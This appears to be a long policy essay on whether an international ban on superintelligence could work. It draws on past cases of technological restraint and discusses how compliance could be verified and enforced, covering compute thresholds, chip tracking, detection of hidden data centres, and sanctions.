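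South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It dismantled six bombs around 1990, after Cuban troops had begun leaving nearby Angola and as the Cold War was ending. The white government also knew that it would soon have to share or surrender power. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up weapons too, but they had inherited theirs from the Soviet Union. Ukraine received promises that others would respect its borders, and governments thinking of disarming today are likely to remember that Russia broke its promise by invading.

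The Non-Proliferation Treaty's contribution is hard to measure, because many early members had already decided against the bomb. Its inspections probably helped most where a government was willing to go without nuclear weapons as long as its neighbours did. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, and would expect inspections to help. Argentina and Brazil, for example, had each worried about the other's nuclear work. In 1991 they created a joint agency to inspect each other's facilities, and both later joined the treaty. But the treaty could not stop a determined member from building a bomb. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

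Cost and alliances mattered at least as much as the treaty. Making the material for a bomb requires large, expensive plants, and a country with a nuclear-armed ally can get some of the protection a bomb offers without building them. West Germany and South Korea could manage without their own bombs partly because the United States kept its weapons. The nuclear record therefore shows that most states can go without a powerful weapon, but not that all of them can at once.

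### Weather weapons and blinding lasers

From 1967 to 1972 American aircraft secretly seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route to its forces in the south, to prolong the rainy season and wash out the roads. Journalists exposed the operation in 1971, senators objected, and the flights stopped the following year. The United States and the Soviet Union then led negotiations for a convention, opened for signature in 1977, that prohibits hostile changes to the environment that have widespread, long-lasting or severe effects.

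Maas credited treaties with ending the weather programmes of the Vietnam era, but the flights over the Ho Chi Minh Trail had stopped five years before countries began signing the Environmental Modification Convention. At most, the treaty made countries less likely to resume such operations. None is known to have done so, but they have had little reason to. The United States never established that the seeding made a great difference, and it could also close a road by bombing it. Cloud seeding for farming remains legal, and China does a great deal of it.

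Blinding lasers were closer to military use. In 1995 the US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes and optical equipment, and a Chinese company was already advertising a blinding laser. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross had been campaigning for a ban for years. That October the United States cancelled its weapon, and states adopted a protocol against using or transferring lasers designed to cause permanent blindness.

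Many people found it horrifying to blind soldiers deliberately. Western armies also had a selfish reason to agree to the protocol, because cheap lasers in enemy hands would have threatened their own troops and pilots. The protocol did not forbid developing blinding lasers, and it let armies keep using lasers for aiming, measuring distances and temporary dazzling. Armies gave up very little, which may explain why none has openly adopted blinding lasers in the three decades since.

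### Human cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within weeks President Bill Clinton had barred federal money for cloning people, and dozens of countries later outlawed the practice. United Nations negotiators tried to write a treaty. Almost every government wanted to ban cloning to produce children, but they disagreed about whether to ban cloning embryos for research too, so in 2005 they settled for a non-binding declaration.

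The restraint on human cloning has held for almost thirty years. A company linked to a religious sect announced the birth of a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced evidence. Technical difficulty was a good reason for caution at first, since Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. It explains less of the restraint since Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys. Doctors and lawmakers also feared for the health of cloned children, and much of the public found the idea repellent.

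Few people had much to gain from human cloning. Infertile couples had other treatments, and a state that cloned its best scientists would have had to wait decades for the children to grow up. Researchers continued to clone animals and, in some countries, early human embryos, so they could have a career in the field without breaking the taboo.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each. Mirror life would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has created it, but scientists fear that a mirror bacterium might evade the immune systems and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check.

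In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror organisms, and the international scientific community then took up the alarm, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reported that some of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, and that they did not believe anybody was still trying to make mirror bacteria. Ruslan Medzhitov, a Yale immunologist in the group, told AAI (2025), an association of immunologists, that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed" because an accidental escape could devastate the whole world.

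As of July 2026, nobody was known to have tried to build mirror life, which experts thought was 10 to 30 years away (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Public bodies in Europe, the United States and China had earlier funded work towards it. Scientists can therefore give up a goal that governments have paid them to pursue, at least when they come to fear it themselves.

Scientists have not agreed where research on mirror life should stop. Mirror-image molecules might make useful medicines, and the US National Academies noted that researchers had begun making mirror DNA and RNA, along with proteins that can make them. In 2026 the Academies published the proceedings of a workshop on how to govern the steps leading to a self-sufficient mirror bacterium. According to *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), an earlier meeting of more than 125 participants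 focused on how safety rules and public discussion could develop alongside the science, rather than on whether the work should ever happen.

The scientists behind the warning organise meetings through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which is trying to settle such rules before anyone can build a mirror organism. GCBR Organization Updates (2026) listed the fund's recent discussions with immunologists and national ethics councils, and its plans to work with African science academies. Starting early helps because no company yet earns money from mirror bacteria. But the restraint is only two years old, and nobody has yet had a finished method and chosen not to use it.

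### How the cases compare

The ratings below are rough judgements. The row for Japan covers the improvement of guns, since the Japanese never gave up guns altogether. The last row is included for comparison.

| Technology | Military value | Profit | Substitutes | Capable actors | Visibility of violations | Public revulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better guns, Japan | Low in peacetime | Low | Existing guns, swords | One government and its lords | Fairly high | Little |
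| Ocean fleets, China | Moderate | Low for the court | Coastal and inland transport | One government | High | Little |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Low | An ally's weapons | Dozens of states | Fairly high | Strong |
| Weather weapons | Low or unproven | Low | Bombing | Several states | Low | Moderate |
| Blinding lasers | Moderate | Low | Guns, dazzling lasers | Several states | High once used | Strong |
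| Human cloning | Almost none | Low | Fertility treatment | Many laboratories | Low before a birth | Strong |
| Mirror life | Doubtful | Low | Mirror molecules | None yet | Low | Strong among scientists |
| Advanced AI | Very high | Very high | Narrow AI, in part | A few companies | Disputed | Mixed |

Low profit is the most consistent feature of the abandoned technologies. CFCs were profitable, but their makers could sell substitutes. Many states gave up nuclear weapons despite their high military value, but these weapons brought in little money, and allies could provide some of the same protection. Unlike advanced AI, none of the technologies in the table combined great military value with great profit.

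Revulsion probably helped prevent the use of blinding laser weapons and human cloning, but it isn't essential, because the Chinese court stopped its voyages without it. Restraint also didn't always depend on violations being easy to detect. A small laboratory could try to clone a person without attracting much attention, yet the taboo has held, probably because so few people want to break it.

### Did anyone want these technologies?

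A sceptic can explain away much of Maas's list by arguing that governments rejected things that were unpromising, expensive or easy to replace. Teller's giant bomb, for example, was easy to replace because an air force that wants to destroy more can drop several smaller bombs.

Maas replied that when a technology fails to appear, people too easily assume that officials saw it was hopeless and would otherwise have raced to build it. His reply is strongest where records show what officials wanted at the time. Swedish commanders asked for the bomb, and the US Army was about to buy its laser, so neither was an idle proposal. But Maas accepted that only a few cases seem to reflect genuine concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public opinion. In others, officials did think the technology unworkable, too costly or redundant, or they were fighting among themselves.

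The research group AI Impacts has used a stricter test. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because it might harm others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three that the group had investigated by late 2023:

- **Geoengineering.** Cooling the planet might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion, but climate scientists and activists have blocked most experiments.
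- **Nuclear power.** Italy banned it, and safety rules in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- **Human challenge trials.** Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought COVID-19 vaccines into use more than a month earlier, but the first such trial came after regulators had approved several vaccines.

Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from these cases in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* He thought strong social norms could hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforced them. Regulators tend to be cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. Limiting a technology's use can also slow its improvement. When countries built fewer nuclear plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaper and safer.

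Korzekwa's greatest doubt was whether anyone had really been tempted to run challenge trials. Society would have gained from earlier vaccines, but it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more. Developers of advanced AI expect to keep much of its value, so they have a stronger reason to resist a ban than any drug company had to demand challenge trials.

### Weapons, not whole fields

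Most of these decisions covered only a weapon or a single use, and the wider field continued. Sweden gave up developing nuclear weapons but built nuclear power stations. Armies still use lasers, farmers still benefit from cloud seeding, and biologists still clone animals. These cases are therefore consistent with Sotala and Yampolskiy's claim that nobody has permanently given up a general, multi-use technology.

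Italy came closest to abandoning a whole field of technology when it closed its nuclear power stations after a referendum in 1987. It could do so because other fuels were available, and it kept importing nuclear electricity from France. The record supports fine-grained relinquishment much more than broad relinquishment. A ban on superintelligence would count as fine-grained if regulators could distinguish superintelligence from the rest of AI as clearly as inspectors can distinguish a bomb from a power station.

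### When rivals press

Outside pressure ended some of this restraint and has made some of it look less secure. Japan rearmed when foreign warships appeared, and support for a South Korean bomb has grown along with North Korea's arsenal. An informal norm can also weaken from within. Climate scientists long treated geoengineering as taboo, until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on it had risen more than twentyfold, according to AI Impacts.

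Even restraint that eventually fails can gain time. If the shoguns did stop the improvement of guns, they did so for about 200 years, far longer than most people who want to pause AI are asking for. But Japan's isolation helped, whereas American and Chinese AI companies can follow each other's progress from week to week.

Maas conceded that AI lacks several features that made past technologies easier to give up. Governments found it easier to drop projects that needed many years of work, had an uncertain payoff and produced nothing profitable along the way. It also helped if one institution controlled the technology or the public disliked it. AI companies, by contrast, sell each new model while they work on the next, and several of them compete. Maas also thought AI shared few of the features that had made coordinated weapons bans possible. He recommended studying restraint as a backup strategy,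 without assuming that it would succeed or even be wise.

Korzekwa added that norms may come too late for AI, because many people have already built careers in the field. And if a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, partial restraint like that on nuclear power would not be enough.

### What can so few cases show?

The case of nuclear weapons shows that states sometimes give up important technologies. The cases do not show how likely the next attempt is to succeed, because Maas was looking for examples of restraint and nobody has compiled a comparable list of failures. They are also too similar to show which feature mattered most. Lasers and cloning both offered little profit, had good substitutes and provoked strong revulsion, so they do not show whether revulsion alone would have been enough.

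It is hard to name even three serious attempts by governments to give up a general-purpose technology. Three failures in a row would be weak evidence that it can't be done, because they would happen one time in eight if each attempt had a 50% chance of success. Ten in a row would justify real pessimism, since at the same odds that would happen only about one time in a thousand.

A global ban on superintelligence would require the leading powers to give up something they badly want, and there is very little historical evidence about whether they would. The countries that gave up nuclear weapons were mostly weaker states, and the United States, the Soviet Union and China were not among them. The leading powers did renounce blinding lasers and weather weapons, and the United States gave up biological weapons, but they judged that they could defend themselves well enough without these weapons.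 American and Chinese leaders would have to reach the same judgement about superintelligence, or come to fear it more than they fear each other.

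## Could secret development be detected?

Even if two governments feared superintelligence more than they feared each other, each would want evidence that the other had stopped developing it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for providing that evidence, with many methods taken from older treaties. Those treaties have a mixed record, and how well they worked depended a good deal on what the banned activity required and what traces it left.

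### What gives a secret project away

A project is easier to find if it needs materials that few suppliers sell, a large site, a lot of electricity or many staff, or if it releases something that outsiders can measure. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explained that making the material for a nuclear weapon takes large plants or gives off detectable emissions, while a team can assemble the weapon itself in a small laboratory. Inspectors have therefore concentrated on the material. Every nuclear weapons programme needs it, so inspectors can miss the other stages and still find the programme.

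The longer a secret project lasts, the more chances there are to find it. Suppose inspectors and intelligence agencies have a 20% chance of finding a hidden site in any one year. The chance that they miss it five years in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so they have a 67% chance of finding it within five years and 89% within ten. But if the project needs only one year, the chance is 20%. This calculation assumes that the odds stay the same each year, which is a little optimistic, because a site that has escaped notice for four years is probably better hidden than most.

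Several weak methods can add up to that 20%. If satellite images have a 10% chance of exposing the site each year, an insider's tip 8% and purchase records 5%, and the three are independent, there is a 21% chance that at least one of them exposes it. Tips become much more likely as a project grows. If each employee has a 1% chance a year of telling an outsider, a team of ten has about a 10% chance of exposure each year, and a staff of 500 has more than a 99% chance.

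### The record of earlier treaties

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has the most impressive detection system. More than 300 stations around the world record vibrations in the ground and sounds in the sea and air, and check the air for radioactive material. Their data go automatically to a centre in Vienna and on to every signatory, so no government has to take another's word. Yahav and colleagues noted that the network identified all six North Korean tests. The first, in 2006, was less than a tenth as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

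Very small explosions are harder to identify. In *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*, Rombach and Wirth discussed an unconfirmed allegation that China had secretly tested nuclear weapons. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Inspectors could settle some of these disputes by visiting the site, but the treaty allows this only once it is in force, and several countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The monitoring network is also still unfinished after decades of work. The CTBTO, which runs it, announced full coverage of underwater sound for the first time in *HA08 North repaired*, after the repair of one station.

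Air measurements also exposed a violation of the Montreal Protocol. By 2010 governments were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the gas was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected and that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded high levels when the wind blew from China. A year later another team used those readings to trace roughly half of the increase, and possibly more, to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

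The monitoring worked, but scientists published their first evidence about six years after the emissions began to rise, a delay the ozone layer could withstand. They could not locate the rest of the increase because much of the world has too few monitoring stations.

Chemical weapons inspectors depend much more on what governments tell them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher et al., 2026) counts 97 production facilities that countries declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention, most of which inspectors have confirmed as destroyed. To check for undeclared sites, any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and that member has no right to refuse. The paper points out that no country has ever used this power. Members had grounds to use it against Syria, which joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.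 But in 2017 a Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun, which investigators proved with samples from the victims and the crater.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has a similar weakness. It monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with some 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and would probably notice if material went missing from one of them. But its inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret weapons programme until 1991, because Iraq had not declared the sites. Governments then gave the agency wider powers in countries that agreed to them. Allison and Herzog observed that detection has tended to improve in jumps after failures like this one, while commercial progress steadily improves the tools for hiding a programme. Even so, they judged that detection was still ahead of concealment.

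The test-ban network and the air stations worked because the evidence crossed borders, so other countries could collect it without the violator's permission. An AI data centre gives off heat and uses power, but it releases nothing that a station in the next country could identify. AI inspectors would therefore be more like the nuclear and chemical inspectors, who have been effective at declared sites but much less effective elsewhere.

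### A draft treaty for AI

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. In November 2025 they published the full text of a treaty to be led by the United States and China. Its main limits are compute thresholds, measured in the number of arithmetical operations used to train a model:

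- Training with more than 10²⁴ operations is illegal.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers may use only methods on an approved list.
- Training with fewer than 10²² operations needs no approval.
- Developers may continue training a model that already existed, but with no more than 10²³ additional operations.

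The top limit is strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about three times that much computation, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They set the limit low to leave a margin for better methods.

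To enforce the thresholds, inspectors need to know where the chips are. The draft gives each country 120 days to move into declared data centres every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small laboratory could do harmless work without permission but would find it impractical to break the main limit.

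Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had supervised its destruction. Inside the data centres, inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared calculations to check that the owners had described them truthfully. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owners would have to switch the chips off.

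The draft also forbids research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. It relies on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and challenge inspections to investigate suspected secret sites. Those inspections must be approved by a council that begins with only the United States and China and decides by consensus. Read literally, these rules seem to let either country block an inspection of itself. Baruch had tried to avoid this problem in 1946 by removing the veto. However, each country would keep its own satellites and spies.

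Rivals have accepted intrusive checks before. For 13 years, a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors stand at the gates of each other's former missile plants, weigh the larger vehicles that came out and sometimes X-ray them. The first treaty on reducing long-range nuclear weapons led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. Inspectors looking for secret AI development would have to make similarly intrusive checks in commercial data centres full of other companies' secrets. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want research into automatic checks that reveal less.

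### How large a data centre could stay hidden?

The supply of new chips gives the best grounds for optimism. The industry depends on TSMC and ASML, and on three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, for the fast memory that AI chips need. Scher and colleagues thought that only two or three plants probably supported the manufacturing process behind most AI chips. China is building its own supply chain, but its factories are also large. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judged that nobody could now build a secret factory for advanced AI chips, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed.

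Finding the chips that companies have already sold is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, compared data centres of different sizes. The next table combines their findings with calculations based on Scher and colleagues' assumption that chips run at half their maximum speed. The last column uses the limit of 10²⁷ operations from two other proposals.

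| Size in H100s | Power | Chance of detection | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 130 MW | High | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | At least 10 MW | Fairly high | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Doubtful | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Low | 4 months | 320 years |

A hidden group with 1,000 chips could pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in under two weeks but would need decades to reach 10²⁷. If dangerous systems require 10²⁷ operations, finding the large data centres is nearly enough, but if 10²⁴ is sufficient, inspectors have to find almost all the small ones too. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

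The ratings assume that nobody is hiding the site. Large data centres need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building, while small ones use the same kind as many shops and offices. In one test, a program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledged that they based the 10,000-chip figure on this single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. But they thought a determined government might hide a site with 10,000 chips or more.

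Inspectors can look for other evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking building designs for hidden rooms and studying suppliers' records, since data centres contain many specialised parts besides chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also suggests analysing power grids, but warns that a government might be able to generate a good deal of electricity in secret.

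Each method also produces false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cited estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If a method wrongly flagged 2% of innocent sites (a made-up rate), inspectors would have to visit about 20 sites out of 1,000, or 600 out of 30,000. At the 0.1-megawatt threshold, they would also have to consider millions of ordinary commercial buildings that use as much power.

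### Missing and smuggled chips

The research group Epoch AI has counted about 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are in China, and various known and unknown owners hold the remaining 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expected that investigators could trace many of those 3.4 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That gap matters because a million chips would fill ten of the largest data centres in the table, although an unknown owner is not necessarily hiding anything.

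Part of the uncertainty comes from smugglers, who get round the American restrictions on chip sales to China by sending the chips through other countries. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with 140,000 as their central figure. The central figure is less than 1% of the chips Epoch AI counted, but it would fill 14 data centres of 10,000 chips each. The range is wide because outsiders know little about the smuggling, and the estimate covers only 2024.

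Most of these smugglers were evading American export rules and had no need to hide the chips from the Chinese government, so under a treaty China might be able to find and declare the chips. American officials would have trouble checking that the declaration was complete, because smuggled chips lack the normal sales records. The United States could also hide chips in military data centres that it would be reluctant to open to Chinese inspectors.

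### How governments could lose the option

Even a system that could catch violators today might fail in a few years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how that could happen. Peter Barnett is one of Scher's co-authors, not the Barnett from Mechanize who considers AI's development inevitable. The paper focuses on four technical changes: untracked chips, training spread over many small sites, better algorithms, and copies of dangerous models. It also lists political obstacles, such as dependence on AI and lobbying by AI developers.

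Untracked chips are a problem even if they are a small share of the total, because a secret project needs only enough for its own purposes. The number of chips outside the big American data centres is growing quickly through both legal sales and smuggling. Governments might also hoard chips if they expected a ban. Barnett thought that once AI hardware had spread widely, collecting it again might be effectively impossible.

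Distributed training would let a developer divide one large job among many sites, each too small to need monitoring. Chips in the same building currently work together much more efficiently than chips linked by the internet, but AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing ways to narrow the gap. Inspectors could respond by lowering the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, limiting their memory or asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic. All of these measures would make the rules more intrusive, and a skilled violator might still evade the traffic checks.

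Better algorithms weaken every compute threshold, because developers need less computation each year to reach the same level of ability. Barnett cited estimates that the requirement falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. Suppose a secret cluster can perform a thousandth of the computation that a dangerous system now requires. If requirements fall 3-fold a year, the cluster catches up after log 1000 ÷ log 3, or about 6.3 years. If they fall 60-fold, it catches up after about 1.7 years. With a 20% chance of discovery each year, inspectors would have about a 75% chance of finding the project within 6.3 years, but only about 31% within 1.7 years.

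Governments could lower the thresholds to keep up. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposed regular reviews by an expert panel, which could test models on a range of tasks and lower the limit when developers reached the same scores with less computation. European law already lets the European Commission revise its compute threshold without a full vote of Parliament. But with lower limits, inspectors would have to find smaller clusters. If the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s fell as quickly as computing requirements, it would reach a single chip after about two and a half years at the slow rate and eight months at the fast one.

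Copying a model is the hardest step to reverse. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but a user can run it on a few. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also produces many copies, and no one knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted, even when it has. A government that waits until a dangerous model exists would therefore have to control its use as well as its training. This is why Barnett wanted any ban to begin before developers had trained such a model, including one that could do AI research by itself.

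Barnett lists what could go wrong but doesn't say how likely each problem is, and he admits that nobody could identify the point of no return in advance. He and Scher both want governments to act early, so they have some reason to stress that time is short. But they also want to show that a ban can work, which makes their account of its weak points more credible.

He proposed some fairly cheap precautions. New chips could report their location, and small customers could rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. Scher and colleagues cited an estimate that chips able to enforce such rules against a capable government would take two to five years to develop. If computing requirements fell 3-fold a year, they would be 9 to 243 times lower by the time the chips were ready.

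### Can anyone prove that research has stopped?

Better algorithms undermine limits on chips, so Scher considered how inspectors could check that scientists were not developing such algorithms. He found 28 possible methods, including interviews, search warrants, lie detectors and sting operations. None can show directly that research is not happening. At best, inspectors can become more confident that it isn't by searching in many places and finding nothing.

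Small experiments are practically undetectable. An earlier study by Barnett found that developers needed fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing power to produce about half of the innovations in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The draft treaty would leave clusters of that size unmonitored. However, many ideas that work in a small test fail in a large model, and some important ones show their full benefit only at scale. To confirm them, a researcher would need more chips and would be easier to find.

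AI researchers are easier to find than their experiments. Scher and colleagues estimated that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI, and a government would find it hard to secretly recruit many of the best. Inspectors could interview researchers regularly, as chemical weapons inspectors can interview staff at the sites they visit. The American government has stationed inspectors full-time at every nuclear power station since 1978, and an AI treaty could place full-time inspectors in the main AI companies too. Any such system would intrude on researchers' privacy.

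Scher thought whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would probably be the best ways to find secret projects. The US financial regulator pays people who report fraud 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for the informant's family. This would work better against a company than against a secretive state, which can watch its scientists and punish their relatives. Even such a state, though, would have to trust everyone it recruited.

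A law can also reduce research without catching many people. Most scientists would stop if their work became a crime, and investors would stop paying for it. Scher guessed that effort on advanced AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a fall to 10% would extend the 6.3 years in the earlier example to 63 years, and the 1.7 years to 17. Both the guess and the assumption that progress slows in proportion are rough, but they show why limits on research could matter more to the treaty than the exact number of operations in its thresholds.

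Inspectors might also catch violators when they tried to use their results. A secret team with a small cluster might invent a better training method but need a much larger data centre to benefit from it. If inspectors reviewed the code for all training at declared sites, they could spot a method that nobody had published or approved. To avoid that review, the team would have to use hidden chips for the larger training run too.

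These checks will become weaker as AI systems take over more of the research. A project that needs 500 specialists today might later need ten people and several hundred chips, leaving far fewer people who could reveal it. The AI systems doing the research would be easy to copy and would not respond to advertisements seeking whistleblowers. Monitoring these systems would raise fewer objections than monitoring people, but inspectors can monitor them only on chips they have already found. Scher therefore considered secret data centres the most serious problem for a ban on research, especially if governments reach an agreement only after AI can do most of the work.

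## What can be done to a state that breaks a ban?

Finding a secret data centre achieves little unless other governments can make its owner stop. In 1946 Baruch wanted penalties that no veto could block, but no arms control treaty since then has provided them. When a government has broken such a treaty, the response has depended on what other governments were willing to do, and has ranged from nothing to war.

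### When does a threat work?

Let *G* be what a government expects to gain by breaking the ban, *p* the chance that others catch it in time, and *F* the cost of the penalty they would then impose. The threat deters if

*pF* > *G*.

If breaking the ban is worth 10 points to a state and the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty has to exceed 20 points to deter it. If other states carry out their threats only half the time, the penalty has to exceed 40. They also have to detect the violation early, because a government that has finished its weapon can use it to ward off punishment.

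The formula assumes that the violator keeps its gain even when others catch it. If they can also shut the project down, the violator gains only when it escapes notice, and the condition becomes *pF* > (1 − *p*)*G*. In the same example, any penalty above 10 is then enough. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which threatens to make the project fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens a penalty that outweighs the gain.

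Most threats of either kind fail to deter a government that expects a decisive gain. If it values superintelligence at 1,000 points and has a 90% chance of being detected, the penalty must exceed 1,111 points, or 111 if other states can also stop the project once they detect it. A government that expected to dominate its rivals might also expect to end their sanctions, so a larger gain can reduce the penalty it expects. Threats also fail when the violator can badly hurt anyone who punishes it, because other states then hesitate to act, however good their evidence is.

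### Sanctions and rewards

The UN Security Council began imposing sanctions on Iran in 2006 for refusing to stop enriching uranium. Over the next seven years Iran increased its number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from a few hundred to about 19,000. In 2012 the United States and the European Union went much further and cut off most of Iran's oil sales and banking, and its oil exports fell by about half. In 2015 Iran agreed to remove two-thirds of its centrifuges, ship out nearly all its enriched uranium and accept closer inspection. In return, other countries lifted most of the sanctions and let it keep a small enrichment programme.

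President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Iran began exceeding the limits a year later. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons. Sanctions had brought Iran to an agreement partly because it could expect relief if it complied. Once compliance no longer brought relief, Iran had much less reason to keep to the limits.

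In December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi announced that Libya would abandon its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Sanctions had hurt Libya for years, the United States had just invaded Iraq, and Western governments had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Historians disagree about which of these mattered most. The nuclear programme was also fairly easy to give up, because most of the equipment was still in crates. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

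In 2011 NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and the rebels killed him. NATO intervened because he was attacking his opponents, but North Korea's foreign ministry called the 2003 bargain a trick to disarm Libya before an invasion. When the American national security adviser, John Bolton, recommended the "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, its government threatened to cancel a summit with Trump.

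A threat to punish a government for continuing is useful only if the government believes it will be left alone if it stops. If a state that obeys the ban still has a chance *r* of being punished, the threat deters only if (*p* − *r*)*F* > *G*. With the earlier figures and an *r* of 20%, the penalty has to exceed 33 points instead of 20.

### Inspectors backed by force

A state can disarm and still be punished, as Iraq was. After the Gulf War of 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and said a trade embargo would stay in place until inspectors confirmed that it had. The inspectors destroyed a great deal, but Iraqi officials hid documents, blocked searches and denied until 1995 that they had made biological weapons. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days for obstructing the inspections. The inspectors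 had left just before the attack, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years.

The United States invaded in 2003 over these weapons but found no stockpiles of them. Its investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed nearly all its remaining chemical weapons in 1991 and had never restarted its nuclear programme. Inspection backed by force had therefore largely disarmed Iraq, but Saddam Hussein had lied so often that outsiders did not believe it. Ordinary Iraqis lived through more than a decade of the embargo and then the war.

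Governments that suspected secret AI research would face the same difficulty, and would sometimes have to risk either punishing an innocent state or ignoring a guilty one.

### Leaving the treaty

A state can also avoid breaking a treaty by leaving it. Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 but suspended it one day before it took effect. When North Korea revived its withdrawal in January 2003, it claimed to need only one more day's notice. Other members never agreed on whether it had left legally. The Security Council did not impose sanctions until after North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006.

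The United States considered bombing the North Korean reactor in 1994, but North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, and American commanders expected a very bloody war. Instead, the two governments negotiated a deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium production for about eight years in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two civilian reactors. North Korea was poor, isolated and not known to have a bomb, yet it was already too dangerous to punish by force. Years of sanctions since then have not made it disarm, partly because China, its main trading partner, has enforced them unevenly.

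### Sabotage and air strikes

States have also attacked weapons programmes directly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several precedents, including Allied sabotage of the German nuclear programme in the Second World War and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. The best-known cyberattack used Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel, which made Iranian centrifuges destroy themselves. The worm probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from MIRI, where Scher works. Iran replaced the damaged centrifuges.

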